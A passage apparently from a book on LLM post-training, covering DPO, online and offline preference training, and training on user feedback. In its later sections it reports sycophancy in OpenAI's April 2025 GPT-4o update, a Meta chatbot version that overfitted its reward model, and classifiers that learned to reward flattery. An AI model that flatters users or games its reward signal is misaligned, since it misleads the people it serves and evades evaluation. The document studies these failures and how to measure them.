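Meta's Llama 3.1 is the clearest large example of DPO with fresh labels. The first Llama 3 models, which Meta (2024) released that April, had used both PPO and DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes the Llama 3.1 models released in July, sets out a process without PPO that the team repeated six times:

1. Annotators compare two responses from different recent models and mark how strongly they prefer one. They can also edit the chosen response to improve it, which gives a ranking of three.
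2. The team trains a reward model on all the comparisons so far, leaving out pairs of similar quality.
3. The best recent model writes typically 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks one.
4. A pretrained model learns to imitate these winners, along with other examples, many of them also written by models.
5. DPO trains the result, mainly on the newest comparisons.

Llama 3.1's reward model is trained on both old and new comparisons, but DPO uses mostly the latest ones because their responses are closer to what the current policy would write. Using newer data partly addresses the coverage problem. The RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* notes that the reward model acts only as a filter and that the process has no online reinforcement learning stage. However, Llama 3.1 was online in the sense of collecting fresh human labels, and it had more rounds of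 them than InstructGPT, which used PPO.

Meta also tried PPO and similar algorithms, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. The report gives no figures for this comparison, so the finding is stronger evidence about Meta's pipeline than about the algorithms in general.

The team set β to 0.1 and left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a message, out of the loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so including them pushed their probability up and down at once, which may have caused the model to repeat itself or stop abruptly. The ordinary DPO loss also allows the chosen response's probability to fall, so the team added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that trains the policy to imitate that response.

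Teams that can't pay raters every round can use a reward model instead. Dong and colleagues published an open recipe for this, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. They trained a reward model on public preference datasets, then ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. In each round, the current policy generated several responses per prompt at two different temperatures, the reward model selected the best and worst, and the team trained the policy with DPO on all the pairs collected so far. They started each round from the previous round's policy to save about half the training time, but kept the original SFT model as the reference. They saw no loss of performance, although continuing from the previous policy had worked very badly in Wolf and colleagues' simulation.

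The final policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares models' answers. An offline DPO version had 22.5% and the SFT model 10.2%. Dong and colleagues could raise the figure to about 45%, but only with a significant drop on academic tests, which suggests that they were then fitting the judge's preferences. They call their method "online iterative RLHF", a term they also use for Anthropic's and Meta's work, but they kept the same reward model and collected no new human labels between rounds, only new samples.

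Meta changed its process again for Llama 4 in April 2025, making DPO, which had been the main method of preference training, a finishing step. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), as quoted in the online notes *llama 4*, gives the order as light SFT, online reinforcement learning and then light DPO, and explains that SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model". *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a compilation of public details, lists the same stages. A likely reason for keeping SFT light is that reinforcement learning has little to choose from when the model nearly always gives the same answer.

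Meta has since followed Llama 4 with Muse Spark, the newsletter Understanding AI reports, so neither Llama process reflects Meta's latest work. DPO is still used elsewhere. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes applying it straight after SFT to models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, with a separate set of preference pairs for each.

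## Experiments that compare online with offline training

Many papers report that online training beats offline training. In most of their experiments, however, a fixed reward model or a program labels the policy's new responses, so the results show the effect of fresh samples but not of fresh human labels.

Two detailed comparisons are of this kind. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used preference models as judges. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model for chat and a program that checked answers for mathematics. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) also collected new labels, but from a reward model that simulated human raters. Anthropic's 2022 equal-size test is the only experiment in the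 table that used human labels.

| Experiment | Renewed in the online version | Source of the new labels | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Responses | A preference model trained on the old comparisons | T5 models, 0.77 to 11 billion parameters |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, chat | Responses | A fixed reward model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | Responses | A program that checks answers | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
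| Asghari and colleagues | Responses and labels | A simulated rater based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma, 9 billion |
| Anthropic's equal-size test | Responses and labels | People | Anthropic's own model, 52 billion |

### One loss on four datasets

By 2024, DPO had raised doubts about whether a policy needs to generate responses during preference training. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with a simulation like Gao, Schulman and Hilton's. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on a set of human comparisons and used it to relabel every pair.

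In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, the researchers trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs. The policy then generated two new responses to each prompt, and the preference model chose the better one. Both policies therefore got all their information about the golden model's preferences from the same relabelled pairs.

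Both versions used a loss called IPO, a relative of DPO:

(ln(π(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x)) − ln(π(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x)) − c)².

Here π_SFT is the SFT model, y_w and y_l are the winning and losing responses, and c is a target for the gap between the two log ratios. Stronger regularisation means a smaller target. In the earlier DPO example, log ratios of +2 and −3 gave a gap of 5. If c were 5, the IPO loss would be zero at that gap, while DPO would keep widening it.

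The researchers ran the comparison on OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and votes from Chatbot Arena. They measured each policy's win rate against a strong fixed policy, using the golden model as judge, and plotted it against KL divergence from the SFT model. At the same divergence, the online policies generally won more often. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, by a clear margin for summaries and helpfulness and a small one for the other two. Both kinds of training eventually led to overoptimisation.

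The set-up gave the offline runs an advantage, because the researchers tried many combinations of learning rate, regularisation and training length for them but only one for the online runs. On the other hand, comparing runs at equal KL divergence leaves out the extra computation that the online runs needed to train a preference model and generate text throughout.

### Which explanations failed

Tang and colleagues tested five possible reasons for the gap. One was coverage, meaning that an online policy trains on a wider range of responses, written at many stages of its own development. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and used them to train a new policy offline. Without shuffling, the pairs would have reproduced the online run step by step. Training on the shuffled pairs was hardly better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena,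 where it came much closer to the online result. Performance fell only when the pairs were far out of order, so a pair seems to help most at around the stage of training when the policy would write such responses itself.

Low-quality responses in the original datasets did not explain the gap either. The researchers had the final online policies write new pairs of responses, which the golden model labelled. These responses were much better than the originals, but offline training on them produced policies only slightly better than the SFT model. In theory, an offline policy should improve on the policy that wrote its data, but here it ended up far worse. The researchers suspect that the theory fails because it assumes that the policy that wrote the data could produce every possible response.

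Accuracy at judging responses does not seem to explain why the online policies wrote better ones. The separate preference model was better than a policy of the same size at predicting which response would win, a difference that Swamy and colleagues later attributed to judging being easier than writing. But offline policies that judged more accurately did not write better responses. The online policies wrote the best responses, but they were right no more than about half the time when used to judge the original pairs.

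The gap also remained on most datasets when the researchers replaced IPO with training the policy to imitate each pair's winner. Chatbot Arena was again the exception, and offline training did at least as well there. With this simpler loss, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training, so coverage may explain more of the gap when training does not also make the losing responses less likely. The researchers tested the last hypothesis, that larger policies would not need fresh samples, by scaling the policy up to 11 billion parameters, and the gap narrowed only slowly.

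Offline training worked better when the data was close to the starting policy. Pairs in which the SFT model had written at least one response gave better results than pairs in which both responses came from policies further along in training. The original datasets were also hard to improve on, probably because the SFT model had learned to imitate their responses. Data close to the starting policy resembles the data at the start of an online run, so the policy can at least make a sound first improvement. A team that can collect only one batch of comparisons should therefore collect them on responses from the model it is about to train.

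These models were small even for 2024, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest. The shuffling test is still useful because it separates the effect of the data's content from the effect of its timing.

### How often to refresh the samples

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested how out of date the samples can be. They used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one to train and one to generate responses. After every s training updates, they copied the new weights to the model generating responses. With s = 1, training is fully online. In offline training, they never copied the weights, so all the responses came from the starting model. They call anything in between semi-online.

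The chat experiments used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An open reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a DPO pair. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with a reference answer, and each pair consisted of a random correct response and a random incorrect one. Problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect yielded no pair and were skipped.

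The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests and GPT-4o's ratings on two chat tests.

| Method | Weights copied | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
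| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved more than half of online DPO's improvement on MATH-500 but only about a quarter of it on AlpacaEval 2. In mathematics, copying the trained model's weights to the model that generates responses every 100 updates worked as well as copying them after every update. In chat, copying every 10 updates appears to lower the Arena-Hard score by 7 points, but the difference was less than 1 point when an older version of GPT-4 was the judge. Copying every 100 updates made chat training unstable, perhaps because 32 updates were enough to go through all the prompts once.

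The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than whether the samples were fresh. Semi-online training could also be more efficient, because one copy of the model can generate a large batch of responses in parallel while another copy trains.

The chat scores measure how well the policy satisfied AI judges. Athene-RM-8B favours long answers, and the online and semi-online policies' responses grew longer during training. The researchers compensated by choosing the final checkpoint on a length-adjusted score. Online training on chat alone, where the reward did not measure mathematical ability, also reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of prompt avoided this loss and achieved 57.3% on MATH-500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

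### When old or borrowed responses work as well

More recent work on reasoning has used much older samples without losing performance. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest such result. GRPO computes its updates as if the current policy had generated the responses. If an older copy generated them, developers usually reweight each token by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. These weights become very noisy as the policies diverge.

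Ritter and colleagues replaced GRPO's objective with one called OAPL, which gives each response a fixed target. The older copy writes a group of responses to a problem, and the software combines their rewards into a baseline:

V = β ln(average of exp(r / β)).

The loss for each response is then

(β ln(π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)) − (r − V))²,

where r is the response's reward and π_old is the policy that wrote it.

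Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 1. The baseline V is then about 0.36. The target log ratio is 0.64 for a correct solution and −0.36 for a wrong one, so training should make each correct solution about 1.9 times as probable as before and each wrong one about 0.7 times. These targets do not change as the policy trains, so the same responses can be used for many updates.

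On three mathematics competitions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with OAPL outperformed one trained with GRPO. OAPL refreshed the copy of the model that generated training solutions every 50 updates, while GRPO's copy was never more than one update behind. In the coding experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model trained for about 400 updates on solutions from its starting version, then generated one new set and trained on that. It matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a form of GRPO, and used about 200,000 samples, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. However, Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints. They also could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score, so they compared their model with the lower score they measured themselves.

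The OAPL result is compatible with the poor results of offline training elsewhere, for three reasons. First, the labels came from programs, and whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on which policy wrote it, whereas a reward model becomes less reliable on unfamiliar responses. Second, OAPL's loss was designed for old data. Third, the policy still received new samples from itself, though infrequently, so the method is closer to semi-online training than to DPO on a fixed dataset. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) similarly finds, also on reasoning tasks, that GRPO can learn from much older samples than developers usually allow if they deal with the resulting instability.

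A fixed dataset can also work well when other models wrote all of it. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) paired responses from two small Qwen models and, without judging individual pairs, always labelled the 3-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. DPO on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The same model reached 63.0 with the preference data from Tülu 3, an open training recipe that used much stronger models to write the responses and GPT-4o to score them.

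Geng and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is better than what the model already writes. This is a reason not to spend heavily on excellent responses for an offline dataset. The finding does not show that offline training matches online training, because both sides of the comparison used offline DPO.

Another of their experiments shows the risk of learning only from differences between paired responses. They trained a model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. Afterwards it averaged 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. The fixed pairs contained no response with too many headings, so nothing in the data discouraged adding more. A rater comparing fresh samples would probably have objected well before that point.

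Responses from other models may be most useful early in training. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that a base Mistral model learned more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own, while Llama and Gemma models that were already instruction-trained learned more from their own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) finds that varied responses help more at first and high-quality ones help more later. Both papers used reward models or similar automatic judges for the labels. A possible explanation for their results is that a weak policy rarely produces responses worth imitating.

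### Renewing the labels too

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how many labels a policy needs when each label can influence which responses raters see next. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. They simulated the rater with a much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This model scored both responses and chose one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

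They compared four ways of collecting and using the labels.

| Method | Who wrote the labelled responses | When the models changed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The SFT model | After all the labels were in |
| Periodic | The latest policy, renewed every 25,600 labels | Both models retrained from the start each round, on all labels so far |
| Online | The current policy | Small updates to both models after every 64 labels |
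| Information-directed | The current policy, with pairs chosen to be informative | Small updates to both models after every 64 labels |

The "offline" method still used fresh samples and lacked only fresh labels, like a single pass through the InstructGPT stages. The experiment therefore tests the effect of fresh labels more directly than a comparison with DPO on a fixed dataset would. The periodic method resembles what Anthropic and Meta did.

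The online method learns a lot from each label. For every prompt, the policy generates 16 responses and the simulated rater compares two of them. The reward model trains on the new labels, and then the policy trains on the pairs the rater compared and on the responses the reward model scores highest and lowest. The policy then trains on 64 more prompts without new labels. The researchers also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. The best version they found did somewhat better than the offline method but was not competitive with the online method.

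### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Developers could go back to an earlier checkpoint or lower the learning rate, but in this experiment both remedies gave worse results than preventing the collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented it by adding a small positive number, ε, to the signal that tells the policy how strongly to reinforce a response:

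signal = P(Y beats Y′) − 1/2 + ε.

Y is the response whose probability the update changes, Y′ is the response it competes with, and P is the reward model's prediction. Suppose the reward model gives the plain Moon story a 73% chance of beating the physics lecture. Without ε, the story's signal is +0.23 and the lecture's is −0.23, which add up to zero. If ε is 0.01, the signals become +0.24 and −0.22. The lecture still becomes less likely, but the upward push on the story is now slightly stronger than the downward push on the lecture.

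The paper shows that this works but does not establish why. A likely reason is that when the signals for two responses add up to zero, they reward only the gap between the two responses' probabilities. Both probabilities can then fall while worse responses become more likely, as can happen with DPO. Signals that add up to slightly more than zero would help keep probability on responses that the policy has written and the reward model has scored.

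### Choosing the pairs to label

Choosing response pairs at random wastes many labels. An ordinary reward model may give each response a 50% chance of being preferred either because it has learned that the two are equally good or because it has had too little training data to predict which is better. A label is far more useful in the second case, but the model's prediction doesn't distinguish the two.

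The information-directed method separates them with an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model. Each member combines a network whose random weights stay fixed with one that is trained on the labels. The fixed networks make the members' predictions differ at first, and training brings the predictions together on the kinds of response that the labels cover. All 100 members share the main body of the reward model, so the ensemble adds less than 5% to the model's size.

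The software can form 120 pairs from 16 responses. For each pair, every member of the ensemble predicts the chance that one response would win, and the software sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. Suppose the ensemble had only four members. If all of them predict 50% for one pair, the variance is 0. If they predict 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% for another, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.125, so the rater sees the second pair.

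In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify the sentiment of a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest is "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice in the second pair shows which answer the rater thinks is right, while a choice in the first would reveal at most a preference about wording. Selecting high-variance pairs would help with the near-ties that became more common as Llama 2-Chat improved.

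### Ten times fewer labels, and the thousandfold projection

The researchers measured each policy's win rate against the SFT model on 1,000 new prompts, with the simulated rater as judge. All three methods that collected new labels during training did much better than the offline one, and the information-directed method did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training on 200,000. At that point the periodic method would still have been in its first round, collecting labels on the SFT model's responses.

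Better use of each label accounts for some of this tenfold saving. The online methods also used the nudge and trained on the best and worst of 16 responses, while the offline method trained on random pairs. Asghari and colleagues developed all four methods by trial and error and did not publish enough detail for others to reproduce them exactly. Their results are good evidence for the whole system, but they do not isolate the benefit of newer labels.

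The simulated rater also makes the task easier in some ways. It labels each batch of 64 immediately and applies the same standard however many it labels. Its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the reward model assumes. It also judges the final policies, so any bad habit that it rates highly counts as an improvement. Human raters would need to work almost continuously alongside the training run, which OpenAI found difficult and stopped doing after its early experiment. However, the simulated rater was far larger than the models trained on its labels, so its preferences were probably too complex for them to copy easily.

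The paper's largest claim, a 1,000-fold saving, is a projection. The researchers fitted each method's win rate with the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n / a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger b means that extra labels reduce the remaining losses faster. Extending the curves, they predict that a million labels used in the information-directed way would match a billion used offline. That stretches the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they tested.

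The projection depends heavily on b. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold saving at a million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The tenfold saving is therefore the more reliable figure. It is larger than the two- to fivefold savings that Asghari and colleagues cite from earlier work that chose comparisons from a narrower range of prompts.

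### Other ways to explore

Even with fresh labels, raters can compare only what the policy writes, so online preference training may still miss good responses that the policy rarely produces, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. Several recent methods try to find such responses, and their papers prove limits on regret, which is the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds of training. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that an earlier method, given one good response and two equally bad ones, may spend an exponentially long time comparing the bad ones with each other instead of with the good one. Their own method compares responses from successive policies, and they prove that its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent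 Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a bonus to kinds of response pair that past comparisons cover poorly. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, deal with circular preferences, which no single score can represent, by looking for opponents that expose what the policy has not yet learned. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) instead uses old comparisons, even from a poor judge, to give online learning a head start. When regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero, but these guarantees hold only under the proofs' assumptions. For example, Li and Yan assume a setting with no prompts, Zhang and colleagues assume rewards that are linear in known features, and Nan and colleagues assume a finite set of possible policies. Li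 and Yan's limit also grows with at least the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model. Researchers can use the bounds to rule out wasteful ways of choosing comparisons, but not to work out how many labels a company's assistant needs or whether its raters will choose well.

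## Learning from the users of a released product

Asghari and colleagues' largest projection involves a billion labels. Paying raters for that many would be very expensive, but users of a popular product react to its output in huge numbers for free. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that programmers accept or reject the suggestions it displays. These reactions concern the model now in use, so they are about as fresh as labels can be. But accepting or rejecting a suggestion is quite different from comparing two answers under written instructions, as raters do.

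### What a reaction records

A rater has to choose between two responses to a prompt, while a user usually sees one and can rate it or ignore it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that such ratings do not fit standard RLHF, which needs comparisons between responses to the same prompt. If one user likes an account of the Moon landing and another dislikes some tax advice, developers cannot tell from those ratings which of two Moon answers is better. They can instead train a classifier to predict whether a response will get a thumbs-up, and use its prediction as a reward. They can also use Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that trains the policy on single responses marked good or bad.

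The users who rate responses are also a self-selected group. Suppose 10,000 people receive a response and 9,000 of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of the others click thumbs-down, the company gets 90 positive ratings and 100 negative ones, so only about 47% of the ratings are positive. Collecting more ratings in the same way would make that figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the true 90%.

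Another problem is that users may rate advice before they see its results. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may rate the answer within seconds but not find out for months whether the advice was good.

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have described which user reactions they collect. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the longest list, from Meta's social chatbots. Several of these reactions are used mainly in A/B tests, in which some randomly chosen users get a new model while others keep the old one.

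| User's action | How developers have used it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | OpenAI added a reward based on it; Meta trained classifiers to predict it | Users may reward flattery |
| Chooses between two responses | OpenAI counts the choices in A/B tests; they could also train an ordinary reward model | Users have no shared standard for choosing |
| Asks for another response | Meta treats it as a sign of the user's experience | The user may only want variety |
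| Continues the chat | Meta trained a classifier to predict a reply within 10 minutes | The reply may be a complaint |
| Accepts or rejects a suggested edit | Cursor gives Tab a positive or negative reward | The user may accept a bug |
| Keeps the edit in the code | Cursor measures it in A/B tests | The user may not have found the bug yet |
| Sends a dissatisfied follow-up | Cursor measures it in A/B tests | Software has to recognise dissatisfaction |

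User signals can also train other parts of a product. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as users switching models by hand. A router mistake sends a request to the wrong model but does not change either model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how much a user signal can matter when it updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

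OpenAI trained its ChatGPT models with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The weights on these signals shaped the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

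OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the rewards, but invented numbers can show how an extra reward might change which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.5, the frank answer scores higher, by 1.1 to 1.0. At a weight of 1, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.2, even though the primary scores are the same as before.

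In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part" once combined with the others. It believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes a test in which OpenAI removed only the thumbs reward, so the size of that reward's contribution is unknown.

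The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no deployment test for it. It decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

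The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the fault because they measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which depend on much the same reactions as the new reward. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained to earn those clicks will also do well in a test that counts them. Anthropic's split-data test similarly could not detect errors that both of its preference models shared.

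OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give testers' impressions more weight, let some users try certain models early, and announce even small updates. For training, it planned to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not explain how it would measure that. A user's satisfaction months later is harder to link to one response than a thumbs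 click is, because it depends on many conversations and on events outside the product.

### Measuring sycophancy in real traffic

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the score as a reward signal. On an offline sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, its successor gpt-5-main scored 0.052, and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040.

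OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. It was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. This is better evidence than the offline scores because the conversations were real. But OpenAI called the measurement preliminary and did not report how common sycophancy had been with GPT-4o. It also did not say whether the grader used in training was independent of the graders used for these measurements. If it was not, part of the measured improvement could be overoptimisation.

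Offline and online tests can give quite different figures for the same model because they cover different conversations. In its later account of GPT-5.1, OpenAI said that its offline evaluations for mental health and emotional reliance were closer to a worst case. They typically used very long conversations in which an older model had already behaved badly. Measurements on live traffic estimate how often a problem occurs in ordinary use, but only after some users have encountered it.

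OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate, before a model's release, how often it will behave undesirably. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's response, has the new model write a replacement and checks it for faults. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered predictions for how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur. Across its GPT-5-series tests, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, the estimate would typically be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. The largest errors were around tenfold, and the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

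The announcement gives no forecast for sycophancy, but the method suits problems like the one in the GPT-4o update, which appeared in everyday conversations that the offline tests had missed. Its main advantage here is that a separate grader, rather than the user, judges the response, so the user's approval cannot hide the fault. The grader still needs the right criteria, and because the simulation covers only a single response, it would probably miss flattery that builds up over weeks.

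### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta used similar signals more cautiously in its social chatbots, characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the underlying model, all built on Llama 3.1. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and the other eight by spring 2025.

For each version, Meta sampled recent chats and filtered them for privacy and safety. It limited any one character to 3% of the sample so that a few popular characters could not dominate. Paid annotators then ranked alternative responses by how engaging they were, either while reading finished conversations or while chatting with the characters. Meta trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on these rankings, fine-tuned the chat model with SFT and DPO, and finished with online reinforcement learning, where the primary reward came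 from the annotators' preferences.

User reactions had a smaller role. For each kind of reaction, Meta trained a classifier to predict whether a response would get it, using the same kind of loss as for a reward model. Meta tried five signals: continuing the chat within 10 minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It used only continuation and thumbs-up, which agreed well with the reward model trained on annotators' preferences.

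Even these two were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer instead of giving it to a useful clarifying question, so the classifier favoured wordy responses over questions. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common, which taught the classifier to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. The classifier also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the chat, and too little to the response it was supposed to judge.

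Finally, the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can therefore predict reactions fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning what makes a response good. Comparing responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does, would cancel much of this error, but it could not add the missing information about quality.

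Meta therefore used the two classifiers only to help choose responses for rejection sampling. This is safer because the policy can imitate only responses that a model has already written, and the main reward model also helps choose them. In reinforcement learning, the policy could keep moving towards whatever the classifiers overrate.

### What the A/B tests found

After the launch, Meta tested each new version against the one in production for seven days, typically giving each 10% of traffic. "Breadth" is the average share of days on which a person used the product. "Depth" is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used it. The last two columns show how often a reward model preferred the new version's responses to the old one's, on prompts from users and on prompts from Meta's internal testers.

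| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward-model win rate, user prompts | Reward-model win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
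| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The largest gain in breadth (8.8%) and the largest gain in depth (19.4%) came from different versions. According to the paper's summary, seven of the eight versions improved on both measures, but in its detailed results only six did, because V8's breadth fell slightly. Only V10, V11, V13 and V14 had statistically significant gains on both.

Some of the improvement came from new features. V9 added image generation on request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version and so accounts for nearly all of V9's gain. In V10, the characters could also send images unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of engagement in that version.

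V12 was the clearest failure. Its win rate under the reward model was high on users' prompts but low on internal prompts, while real users engaged no more often and sent less. The team concluded that V12 had overfitted to the reward model, and set a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%. The paper states that V13 to V15 all kept to this limit, but its own results show that V14 reached 68.1% on users' prompts, and V14 had the largest gain in breadth. V11 also did well at 66.5%. The gap between win rates on users' prompts and internal prompts looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version, though one failure is little evidence for any rule.

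The project also provides evidence that labels from a live product go out of date. A reward model trained on comparisons up to mid-November 2024 predicted 61.9% of the choices in late December's batch of finished conversations. After the December comparisons joined its training data, this rose to 74.2%. For live chats with annotators, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 66.9%. Nie and colleagues do not say whether they held these test comparisons out of training, so memorisation may explain part of the improvement. Reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations also produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training on prompts from older models' conversations.

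One of the paper's smaller experiments showed that a policy can pick up an unwanted style even when the reward model doesn't reward it. The team removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so that it could not reward their use. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps, because it was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations. The team therefore had to clean up the training prompts too.

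### Whether engagement measures benefit

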